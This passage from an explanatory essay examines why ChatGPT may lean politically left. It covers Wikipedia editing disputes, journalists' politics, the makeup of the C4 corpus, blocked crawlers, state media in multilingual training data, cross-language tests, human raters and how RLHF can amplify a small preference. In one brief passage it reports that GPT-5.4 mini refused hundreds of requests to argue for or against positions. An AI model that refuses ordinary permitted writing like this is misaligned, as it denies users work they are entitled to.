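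On 22 June, the community banned him from editing. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) quotes the closing decision, which found general agreement that he had canvassed outside Wikipedia and was not there to build the encyclopaedia. Many editors also believed he was encouraging people to reveal the identities of anonymous administrators. He thinks administrators should have to identify themselves (Berkman Klein Center, *A Wikipedia Founder Is Barred From Editing Articles on the Site*, 2026).

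Sanger called the process a kangaroo court and said a mob had blocked him for trying to bring in a more diverse group of editors. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* defends the rule against canvassing, because outside invitations bring in people who already favour one side. One editor who commented on the Signpost's report argued that a reprimand and a short ban would have been enough.

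404 Media reports that the project's aims alone would not have justified a ban under Wikipedia's policies, so the case is poor evidence that the site excludes conservatives for their views. The case may still discourage some conservatives from joining. None of this can explain why ChatGPT leaned left in 2022, but it could affect the articles that future models learn from.

### Journalists and what they publish

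American journalists have moved away from the Republican Party over the past 50 years. Willnat, Weaver and Wilhoit surveyed 1,600 of them for *The American Journalist Under Attack* (2022). Only 3.4% identified as Republicans, down from 26% in a comparable 1971 survey, while the share of Democrats was about 36% in both. The overall lean is hard to measure because 52% identified as independents, and many independents regularly vote for the same party.

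A newspaper's politics can differ from those of its reporters, because owners and editors decide what it stands for. *Journalists in the UK* (2016), a Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism report that Rozado also cited, found that just over half of British journalists placed themselves left of centre and about a quarter right of centre. Yet several of the country's best-known newspapers, including the Daily Mail and the Sun, lean right.

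Hassell, Holbein and Miles emailed political journalists in the United States about a fictional candidate whose politics they varied at random (*There is no liberal media bias in which news stories political journalists choose to cover*, 2020). The journalists were about equally willing to cover conservative and liberal candidates, although most of them were liberal. The experiment tested whom they would cover but not how they would write the story, which matters more for a model that learns from the wording.

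In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro used their phrase index to measure the language of American newspapers and found that it tended to follow the politics of local readers. Readers' preferences explained about 20% of the variation in slant between newspapers, and who owned them explained far less. Large newspapers are usually based in large cities, which mostly vote Democratic, so their text could lean left even if their reporters did not.

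### How much of a corpus these institutions write

Rozado expected influential institutions to dominate the training text. Kevin Schaul, Szu Yu Chen and Nitasha Tiku (2023) of the Washington Post tested a similar idea on C4 in *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI like ChatGPT sound smart*, ranking the dataset's websites by how much text each supplied. A patent database came first and Wikipedia second. Five of the top ten were news sites: the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the Guardian, Forbes and HuffPost. The Russian state-funded site RT was 65th, and the right-wing site Breitbart was 159th.

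The ranking makes news look more important than it is. The New York Times supplied about 0.06% of the tokens and Wikipedia about 0.19%. Business and technology sites each supplied more text than news sites. Religious sites supplied about 5%. Most of that text was probably Christian, since 14 of the 20 largest religious sites were. The rest included shops, forums, blogs and fundraising pages.

By volume, then, establishment institutions did not dominate C4. Their share of political text is arguably a better measure, since a shop's product descriptions contain no opinions about taxes, but it does not fully support the claim of dominance either. If 5% of a corpus like C4 were political and every New York Times article counted as political, the newspaper would supply about 1.2% of the political text. Even a few dozen newspapers of that size would leave room for many other writers.

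Those other writers include many conservatives, since even the small right-leaning share that Ceron and colleagues found amounts to millions of documents in a web-scale corpus. Left-leaning documents are more numerous. Some came from newspapers and universities, and others probably came from campaign groups, blogs and forum users unconnected to either.

The institutions could also have more influence than the amount of text they produce suggests, because quality filters such as GPT-3's tend to keep formal writing and because people outside the institutions repeat what they publish. A newspaper report can lead to hundreds of blog posts and forum threads that adopt its terms, even when the writers disagree with it.

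### Licensing deals and blocked crawlers

OpenAI also obtains text through agreements with publishers, including the Associated Press, Axel Springer, News Corp, Condé Nast, Vox Media, the Atlantic, the Guardian and the Washington Post. These publishers are more politically varied than one would expect from Rozado's argument. News Corp owns the New York Post, the Wall Street Journal and the Sun, and Axel Springer publishes the conservative German newspapers Bild and Die Welt. Several of the others lean left.

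OpenAI licensed part of the Associated Press's archive for training, while the announcements of its deals with the Guardian and the Washington Post focused on showing their journalism in ChatGPT's answers. The contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much text from each publisher goes into training.

The amounts of licensed text are probably small compared with the whole corpus. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's corpus has at least 10 trillion tokens. If a publisher licensed an archive of 10 million articles averaging 1,000 tokens each, those 10 billion tokens would be at most 0.1% of the corpus. If 5% of the corpus were political, and every article in the archive were too, the archive would make up at most 2% of the political text. OpenAI could raise that share by repeating the archive in training, but a single deal is unlikely to change a model's politics by much.

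Blocking AI crawlers could instead shift the training data to the right. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to copy. In January 2024, Kate Knibbs reported in Wired's *Most Top News Sites Block AI Bots. Right-Wing Media Welcomes Them* that almost 90% of 44 leading American news sites blocked AI crawlers, according to data from the AI-detection company Originality AI. None of the leading right-wing outlets the company checked, including Fox News, the Daily Caller and Breitbart, blocked them.

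If OpenAI's crawler respects these instructions, as the company says it does, the news text it now collects from the open web should lean further right than before. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) estimated that robots.txt restrictions had come to cover about 5% of all text in C4 and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

A block does not remove copies that crawlers made earlier. Other websites also quote and republish news articles, and a licence can restore blocked access. The blocks have evidently not reversed ChatGPT's lean, which was still clear in the Washington Post's test of June 2026, more than two years after Knibbs's report.

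### Expert findings that sound political

Some of what critics attribute to the politics of institutions reflects what experts have found. Rozado accepts this and thinks a chatbot can legitimately say that vaccines do not cause autism, because the evidence supports it. But he wants neutrality on abortion, immigration and the death penalty, where people disagree about values.

Many political questions, including those about taxing the wealthy, combine facts and values. In Rozado's tests, ChatGPT favoured more environmental regulation. A single report often contains both an estimate of what a rule would achieve and a recommendation to adopt it, so a model could easily absorb the two together.

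Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *How Chatbots became Political* (2024) that a left-leaning view of what counts as settled science or misinformation can seem normal to technology companies. He says a model may then apply the political preferences it learned from those topics to many others. For example, if the writers who explain climate science most accurately also tend to support higher taxes on the wealthy, a model may associate an expert's tone with those views and favour them when a user asks for a factual answer about tax.

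Mowshowitz offers this as a possibility, and research on open corpora has not tested it directly. If he is right, the slant would be hard to remove by changing the sources, because a developer who gave less weight to the documents that carry the political preferences would also lose some of the best explanations of the science.

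## How answers change with the language of the question

Outsiders cannot remove newspaper or university writing from ChatGPT's training text to see how its answers change, but they can ask it the same question in different languages. Walker and Timoneda compared Polish with Swedish because each is written mostly in one country. Since the same model answers in both languages, the text each society produced is a likely reason for any difference between the answers.

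This works less well for English or Spanish, which people write in many countries with different politics. It also assumes that nothing else changes with the language. A translated question can have a slightly different meaning, and models tend to be less capable in languages with little training text. Post-training may also cover English more thoroughly, which would leave answers in other languages closer to the base model's.

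### Abortion and Catalan independence

Walker and Timoneda had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 complete the sentence "A woman who has an abortion is" in English, Swedish and Polish. They collected 500 completions for each combination of model and language, and coders marked each one as liberal or not. Coders counted a completion as liberal if, for example, it said that the woman was in charge of her own body. They marked "guilty of murder" as not liberal, along with neutral completions, such as one about how often such women visit a doctor.

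| Language | Liberal completions, GPT-3.5 | Liberal completions, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 129 (26%) | 448 (90%) |
| Swedish | 147 (29%) | 213 (43%) |
| Polish | 109 (22%) | 161 (32%) |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave more liberal answers in Swedish than in Polish, which matches public opinion in the two countries. The gap was modest, at about 8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 10 for GPT-4, but unlikely to be due to chance. Words such as "murderer" and "monster" were more common in Polish completions, while Swedish completions more often said that the woman was allowed to choose.

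The article reports much higher probabilities than these shares, at 43% in Polish and 53% in Swedish for GPT-3.5, and 57% and 67% for GPT-4. These come from a statistical model that Walker and Timoneda fitted to the coded answers. With 500 answers in each group, the model's probabilities should be close to the raw shares, and Walker and Timoneda don't explain why they aren't. The direction of the effect is the same in both, but the raw counts are the safer guide to its size.

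The three prompts differ in more than language. The Polish one is in the past tense, and the Swedish one reads oddly because it ends with an extra "det" ("it"). Small changes in wording can change a model's answers, so some of the gap may come from these differences rather than from the language.

The second subject was Catalan independence, tested with the prompt "The independence of Catalonia will be". GPT-3.5 completed it with a statement against independence 169 times in Spanish and 64 times in Catalan. GPT-4 did so 84 times in Spanish and 14 times in Catalan. GPT-3.5's Spanish completions included "a catastrophe" and "economic suicide", while its Catalan ones included "the greatest victory". The count of 64 is slightly uncertain because the article's two figures for GPT-3.5 in Catalan add up to 400 completions instead of 500.

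This comparison is arguably better than the one on abortion, because most of the text in both languages is about the same events in the same country. Latin Americans also write in Spanish, but Walker and Timoneda argue that few of them care about Catalan independence. GPT-4 repeated itself in 357 of its Spanish answers and 276 of its Catalan ones, so its results are weaker evidence than they appear from the totals. Most of its Spanish answers against independence said that only the Spanish government could decide the matter, which is close to describing Spanish law.

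The researchers also translated 377 tweets by members of the US Congress into Swedish and Polish, and had the models place each tweet on a scale from extreme left to extreme right. Both models labelled more of the tweets left-leaning in Swedish than in Polish. Walker and Timoneda connect this with Sweden's more left-wing politics, but the opposite result would have fitted their theory just as well, because a tweet that looks left-wing to a Pole may look centrist to a Swede. The prompts listed the options in a different order, starting with the extreme left in Swedish and the extreme right in Polish. A model that tends to pick options near the start of a list would produce the same gap.

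### Whether filters made GPT-4 more liberal

GPT-4 gave more liberal answers on abortion than GPT-3.5 in all three languages. Walker and Timoneda write that the difference "can only be attributed to OpenAI's filtering methods". They use "filtering" largely to mean reinforcement learning, not a separate moderation filter.

But GPT-4 also had newer training text and, by the figures they cite, about ten times as many parameters. GPT-3.5's text ends in September 2021 and GPT-4's in April 2023. Between those dates, in June 2022, the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. GPT-4 could therefore have learned from the wave of American writing about abortion that followed. That writing would affect the English answers most, and those did change most.

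The two models also differ because the researchers used a version of GPT-3.5 that continues text with little filtering, whereas GPT-4 is an assistant. Walker and Timoneda note that most of GPT-4's non-liberal answers were much more neutral than GPT-3.5's, but they put "murderer" and a neutral statistic in the same category, so their coding doesn't capture any shift from hostile answers to neutral ones.

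Post-training is still a plausible cause. American support for abortion lies between Polish and Swedish support, so if the models only reflected each society's text, their English answers should fall between their Polish and Swedish ones. GPT-3.5's did, but GPT-4's English answers were liberal more than twice as often as its Swedish ones. Differences in public opinion don't explain that. Walker and Timoneda say OpenAI concentrated its filtering on English, which would explain it.

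However, GPT-4 labelled fewer of the tweets left-leaning than GPT-3.5 did, in both languages, which does not fit a general push to the left. The researchers suggest that the filters introduce a liberal slant only on sensitive subjects such as abortion. That may be right, but comparing the two models cannot show it, because they differ in many other ways.

### From Chinese state media to the model's answers

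Walker and Timoneda inferred the influence of training text from the answers alone. In a May 2026 Nature article, Waight and colleagues also examined the training text. They ran six studies, five of them mainly about China, where the government scripts some of the news in newspapers.

In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open multilingual dataset derived from Common Crawl, for Chinese documents that shared five-word sequences with scripted news or with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the dataset, about 41 times the rate for Chinese-language Wikipedia. Match rates reached 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, according to their companion website.

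UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* reports that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest came from other pages, where the same phrases had spread through reposts and apps. A developer who blocked every official site would therefore keep most of this material. Tilde's blocklists for Russian text had a similar weakness.

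CulturaX is an open dataset, so finding state media in it does not show that OpenAI trained on the same text. The second study tested this indirectly by giving commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media and recording how often they produced the second half. They did so 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as for phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. A model is unlikely to guess a distinctive phrase, so the models had probably learned these in training, though perhaps from pages that quoted state media to criticise it.

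In the third study, the team continued pre-training Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on as few as 6,400 documents from state media, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese, where 50% would have meant no change. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' own account of their work in Good Authority, gives an example. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after the extra training it answered that China was a democratic country.

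Further training on neutral text can also change a model's answers, so this experiment's comparison groups make it stronger than many others on political text. Waight and colleagues also trained the model on general Chinese web text and on state media that the government had not scripted. Scripted news had the largest effect and general web text the smallest. The effect of scripted news also carried over to questions in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.

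The researchers say in Good Authority that the 80% result needs caution because models respond more strongly to documents that developers add late in training. In an ordinary corpus, the same documents would be mixed with billions of others from the start, so the 80% is not an estimate of state media's effect on ChatGPT.

The fourth and fifth studies tested commercial models. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which language had been used. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of comparisons. For other questions, the result was no different from chance, so GPT-3.5 was not more positive about everything in Chinese. The researchers found the same pattern with questions from real users and with questions about Russia and North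 Korea.

The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The researchers asked models about each country's government and institutions in that language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language favoured the government more than the English answer did. The models in the article are now old, but the team reports in Good Authority that it found the same pattern when it repeated the test with GPT-5.5 for 38 countries.

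A link across countries does not establish the cause, as the researchers acknowledge. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in many other ways. For example, there is little Turkmen text online, and a model that knows a language poorly might write blander and more positive answers in it. The Chinese studies make state media a more convincing explanation because they show that state media text appears in a training dataset and demonstrate its effect in an experiment. It is unknown how much of this text ChatGPT learned from.

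Censorship may also affect a model's answers by stopping newspapers from criticising the government, which leaves less criticism in the training data even if that data contains no scripted articles. The Llama experiment tested only the effect of adding state media, not the effect of missing criticism.

The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, or that the companies wanted to please those governments. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that chatbots give powerful actors a new reason to think strategically about the text they put online. A government that now publishes for its own citizens could start publishing text to influence chatbots' training data.

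### How much state media other languages contain

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured state media in many more languages. From FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections of web text for training models, they extracted 118 million articles published on the websites of state media in 136 countries. Their definition of state media includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they also used ratings from the State Media Monitor database to record whether each outlet was editorially independent or under government control.

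| Language | State media as a share of all pages | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

State media matter most in languages with little other text. In Belarusian, state-controlled outlets supply almost 5% of all pages, and probably a much larger share of those about politics. Independent public broadcasters supply a similar share of pages in Norwegian Nynorsk and Māori. State-controlled outlets supply only 1.0% of pages in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, because people publish so much else in those languages.

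Li and colleagues' figure of 0.2% for Chinese counts only pages on the outlets' own websites, whereas the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found earlier also includes copies elsewhere. In the earlier study, 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, which is about 0.2% of the Chinese documents. The two studies used different datasets and lists of sites, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that counting by website misses most state media text.

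Among English pages from state media, the share that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mainly because independent state media declined. Independent outlets fell from about 0.22% of all English pages to 0.01%, while controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% to 0.18%. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to publishers that blocked web crawlers, most of them independent.

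The figures use the 2025 ratings for every year. This affects them because State Media Monitor reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled in 2025, and the agency's outlets supply a large number of English pages. With the 2022 ratings, the share still rises, from 33% to 82%, so the trend does not depend on using the 2025 ratings.

Li and colleagues found English-language articles from Russian outlets saying that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian ones said that Russia had annexed it. They also asked four models, including GPT-4o, which country various disputed territories belonged to. When they supplied articles from one country's state media with the question, the answers moved towards that country's claims. Articles in English, which these outlets write for foreigners, had the strongest effect.

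### When a language does not match its country

A larger study, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, in 16 languages and on 14 topics. It found that answers matched the politics of each language's speakers less consistently than the evidence so far might suggest.

For each combination of language, topic and model, the researchers had the model write ten texts for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They trained a program to tell the texts for and against apart, then used it to score how close the neutral texts came to either side. Most of the variation, 88%, came from differences between the ten prompts in each group. Of the rest, language accounted for 62%, topic 26% and the choice of model 12%. Switching languages would therefore change the balance of a neutral text more than switching from ChatGPT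 to another chatbot would.

No language leaned the same way on every topic. On democracy, neutral texts were closest to the case in favour in Arabic and to the case against in Japanese, which is not what the political systems of the countries concerned would suggest. The researchers also compared the scores with the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and found no significant match on any of the 11 topics it covers. But with only 16 languages, the comparison could detect only a strong link.

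This result doesn't contradict the findings on Polish and Swedish, because the method compares a neutral text with the arguments that the same model writes for and against in the same language. If both sides of a debate are more conservative in one language, the neutral text can be more conservative too and still fall halfway between them. The study also included only two of the languages that Walker and Timoneda used for their main comparisons, English and Spanish.

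Translation could explain part of the effect. All the models received the same translated phrases, so an odd translation would push them all in the same direction. Amayuelas and colleagues estimated this risk by replacing one word in the prompt with a near-synonym, such as "about" with "regarding". This moved the score by 0.16 on average, more than half the 0.28 shift from changing the language. Changing the model moved it by 0.09.

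Some imbalances were similar across models and languages. When another model judged whether each pair of texts gave equal help to both sides, it found the most unequal pairs on gender, immigration and climate change. All 11 models helped the "for" side more often. On these topics, that meant supporting gender policies, migration and environmental policies, mostly left-leaning positions in the United States. GPT-5.4 mini helped the "for" side more in 12.5% of pairs across all topics and the "against" side more in 3.7%. It also refused more requests than any other model, declining 256 times to write against a position and 107 times to write for one.

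### Western values in every language

Surveys of values also suggest that part of ChatGPT's outlook stays the same across languages. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five of OpenAI's GPT models with surveys of people around the world. All five fell near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on a well-known cultural map, where one axis runs from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Telling a later model to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's for 71% to 81% of countries, but did not remove the Western default.

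One possible reason is that American companies build these models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten American models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and ten Chinese ones. The Chinese government requires Chinese models to embed socialist values. The researchers gave the models two questionnaires in English and Chinese and compared their answers with those of thousands of American and Chinese people. One questionnaire had 36 statements about moral principles such as care, loyalty and purity. The other had 19 World Values Survey questions on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty can be justified.

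All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On a scale where 1 means two sets of answers have the same pattern and 0 means they are unrelated, the models' similarity to Americans on the World Values Survey questions was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. Asking questions in a group's own language raised the similarity to that group by only about 0.04, and telling the model it was from that group's country had about the same effect. Chinese models leaned slightly less toward American answers than American models did.

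The questionnaire on moral principles is weaker evidence because it doesn't distinguish the two countries well. Even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, though the models' tilt towards Americans was much larger. On the other questionnaire, GPT-4 and GPT-4o always refused to answer some questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, so the researchers left them out of its main comparison.

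Chinese models share the tilt, so the politics of OpenAI's staff cannot fully explain it. A more likely explanation is that American and Chinese developers train on much of the same English web text, and perhaps on text that American models have written. Post-training may also add a geopolitical slant.

These small effects of language don't necessarily conflict with the 75.3% that Waight and colleagues found, because the questions were very different. Chinese text about China's leaders is plentiful, and the state controls much of it. For a question about divorce or loyalty, though, a model can rely on what it learned in English even when it answers in Chinese. Haslett and colleagues review research in which newer models tend to answer ethical questions more consistently across languages. They point out that this can mean Western values persist in every language.

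A model can have a Western outlook without leaning left. The survey comparisons treat Americans as a single group, although Republicans and Democrats disagree about many of the actions in the questionnaire. A model could therefore match the American average exactly and lean neither way in American politics. The results help explain why ChatGPT might seem liberal to a user in Cairo or Warsaw, but they do little to explain why it seems left-leaning to a user in Ohio.

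### From state media to newspapers and universities

Waight and colleagues showed that an institution can shape a model's answers without owning or regulating the model, which they call "institutional influence". According to UC San Diego, they think powerful institutions other than governments may also be able to shape large amounts of online text. Western newspapers and universities are obvious candidates. If they lean left, as David Rozado argued, their writing could affect ChatGPT in the same way.

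The best reason to expect Western institutions to influence a model's answers is that pre-training works the same way whoever wrote the text. But the Chinese government can order many newspapers to print the same article and can suppress replies, which no Western newspaper or university can do. Staff at Western institutions may share an outlook, but they disagree in print, and their critics can publish too. Each document they produce therefore probably has less influence than a piece of scripted news, although these institutions produce far more English text than any government does.

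In the study of 37 countries, where the press was freest, answers in the national language were about as favourable to the government as answers in English, and sometimes slightly less so. This does not settle the matter, because a left-leaning press would criticise a conservative government and so would not necessarily make a model favour the government. The comparison also uses English as the baseline, so it would miss any lean that Norwegian and English text share.

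Walker and Timoneda's results do not identify particular institutions either. Polish text on abortion includes the writing of priests, journalists, politicians and forum users, and any of them could account for a difference between Polish and Swedish answers. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Feng and colleagues, in which left- and right-leaning news generally moved models in opposite directions. This shows that partisan news can shift a model, but not that the press as a whole shifts ChatGPT to the left.

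A more direct test would repeat the Llama experiment with Western text. Researchers could take three copies of an open model and continue pre-training each on a different kind of writing about tax, abortion and immigration: newspaper articles for the first, academic writing for the second, and other English web pages for the third. If the first two moved further left than the third, journalism and academic writing would be a likely cause of the bias.

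## Human raters, example answers and reward models

A base model learns from text from newspapers, forums and universities. To turn it into an assistant like ChatGPT, OpenAI pays people to write example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and to compare the model's answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The values of these people, and of the employees who select and instruct them, can enter the model at both steps.

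OpenAI described this work in most detail for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT built on GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports who the workers were and what OpenAI asked them to do.

### The people who trained InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. For SFT, they wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written. For RLHF, they ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers. They ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gave six to 36 pairs to compare, so the reward model learned from hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

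Nineteen of the contractors answered a survey. 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest came from seven other countries, including Albania, Brazil and Zimbabwe. About 90% had a university degree, and most were under 35. The survey included no questions about their politics. With so few Americans, loyalty to an American party is unlikely to explain any slant in InstructGPT, though young graduates in Manila or Dhaka may share some social views with those in the United States.

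OpenAI's researchers had more influence than these figures suggest, because they chose the raters. Candidates took a test in which they flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political text, and ranked answers by quality. The researchers did the same tasks and looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time or more. Candidates who disagreed with them about which political remarks were offensive were therefore less likely to be hired.

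The test does not seem to have produced an unusually like-minded group. The raters agreed 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that had not taken the test agreed 77.3% of the time. Without ties, two raters would agree about 73% of the time if 84% of raters preferred the same answer in every pair. These rates cover all subjects, and agreement on political questions could easily be lower.

Few of the prompts were about politics. Contractors marked as sensitive 6.9% of the prompts used for ranking and only 0.9% of those used for example answers. That 0.9% is about 115 prompts, so a handful of writers could have determined how the example answers treated sensitive subjects. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person compare the answers to a prompt, so most rankings for political questions reflected one person's judgement.

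The instructions also mattered. Contractors had to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Under the part of the evaluation instructions that OpenAI published, raters had to favour answers that correct a false premise, for example when a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. They also had to mark down answers with biased language against a group. Raters can look up whether Clinton went to jail, but they might disagree about whether an argument against admitting transgender women to women's sports is biased language or a legitimate view.

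Instructions to raters can also have unintended effects. OpenAI told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this taught InstructGPT to hedge. When a user asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The same hedging on a political subject could make a well-established finding look like an open question.

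Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of the raters, the researchers who wrote the instructions, and the customers who supplied the prompts. They do not claim that it reflects human values in general. OpenAI had picked most of the customers from a waiting list that started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the employees' networks.

This small group still changed the model greatly. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Post-training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-3.

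### Who rates the answers now

The makeup of OpenAI's raters has changed before. In 2020, the company recruited its own raters for an experiment on summarising text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the 21 who answered a survey as more likely to be White and American. Two years later, most of the InstructGPT raters who answered a survey came from outside the United States.

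AI companies have since turned to specialists. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that startups now contract with lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers. One of these startups, Handshake, began as a job site for college graduates, and its revenue from AI training has reached an annual rate of nearly $1 billion. Business Insider (2026) covered a pay dispute between Handshake and contractors who helped train ChatGPT.

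This change could move the raters' politics to the left, because Americans with postgraduate degrees vote Democratic more often than other Americans. But a doctor who grades answers about drug interactions has little opportunity to express a political preference. Who grades the answers about immigration and abortion would matter more, and that information is missing from the published accounts. For the two 2025 models it covered, Stanford's transparency report gave OpenAI no points for disclosing where its data workers live or what instructions they receive.

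### How a small preference becomes a large one

RLHF can exaggerate a slight preference among raters. Suppose answer A supports higher taxes on the wealthy and answer B opposes them. The reward model gives each answer a score, its reward, and developers train it so that the scores predict the raters' choices. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual formula:

share of raters who prefer A = exp(reward of A) ÷ [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)]

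Here exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The gap between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

Developers then train the assistant to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training aims for:

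tuned probability of an answer = base probability × exp(beta × reward) ÷ Z

The base probability is the probability the model gave the answer before this training, usually after SFT. Beta sets how strongly the training follows the reward, and Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

If the two answers start with equal probability and beta is 5, the training multiplies the odds of A by exp(5 × ln 1.5), which equals 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6. The model then gives A 88% of the time, although only 60% of the raters preferred it.

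| Raters who prefer A | Reward gap | Answers that are A, beta of 1 | Answers that are A, beta of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.12 | 53% | 65% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 88% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 99.6% |

With a beta of 1, the model reproduces the split among raters, and with a higher beta it exaggerates the majority's share. InstructGPT's setting corresponds to a beta of 50. At that value, even a 53% majority would make A more than 99% likely. Actual training only approximates the formula, and OpenAI mixed pre-training text into this stage, so the real effect was probably much smaller.

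A slant in the training text multiplies the effect. If the model already favoured A by 70 to 30 before RLHF, as in the earlier example of a corpus about taxes, the same raters and a beta of 5 would raise A to 95%. If it had favoured B by 80 to 20, A would still reach about 65%.

The majority need not be large, and a bias in a minority of judgements can create it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a case in which stress affects a fifth of the judgements and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer one answer, which turns an even split into 53% to 47%. The paper presents the effect of stress as a hypothesis and has no data from raters, but the arithmetic would be the same if the cause were politics.

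Adding more raters of the same kind would not remove the tilt, because averaging cancels out only random disagreements. Raters who share an employer and working conditions may also judge alike. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters would provide only as much information as 48 independent ones if judgements within groups of 200 raters had a correlation of 0.1.

Leaving out ties can also give a minority more weight. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's raters to mark answers of similar quality as ties, then excluded the ties from the reward model's training. If 100 raters compared answers A and B, and 80 called it a tie, 12 preferred A and 8 preferred B, the reward model would be trained only on the 20 who chose. It would learn a 60% preference for A, although only 12% of all the raters preferred it.

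Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research by Sap and colleagues on a related task, which shows that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which texts they label as toxic. How strongly this applies to OpenAI's raters is unknown.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers, without a reward. The slant it gives the model depends on who wrote those answers and which subjects they cover. In OLMo 3's SFT data, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.28 to 1.

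### Reward models trained only on facts

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model that never learned from raters' opinions would be neutral, as it should be if the raters' politics were the whole problem. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. They recorded which statement in each pair earned a higher reward.

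The researchers first tested three open reward models that other developers had trained on standard preference data. All three gave higher average rewards to the left-leaning statements. The slant was stronger in the larger models, but the three also differed in their training data and methods.

The researchers then trained 12 reward models of their own to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained three sizes of Pythia, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, on each of four sets of facts. One set covered school science, another drew on Wikipedia, a third contained questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini wrote the fourth. Eleven of the 12 models gave higher rewards to the left-leaning statements, and the larger ones usually leaned further left.

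The slant varied by issue. The table gives the average reward for right-leaning statements minus the average for left-leaning ones, calculated from the study's regression results. Negative numbers mean the models scored left-leaning statements higher on average. The two columns use different reward scales, so the sizes of the numbers can't be compared between them.

| Topic | Existing reward models | Reward models trained on facts |
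|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

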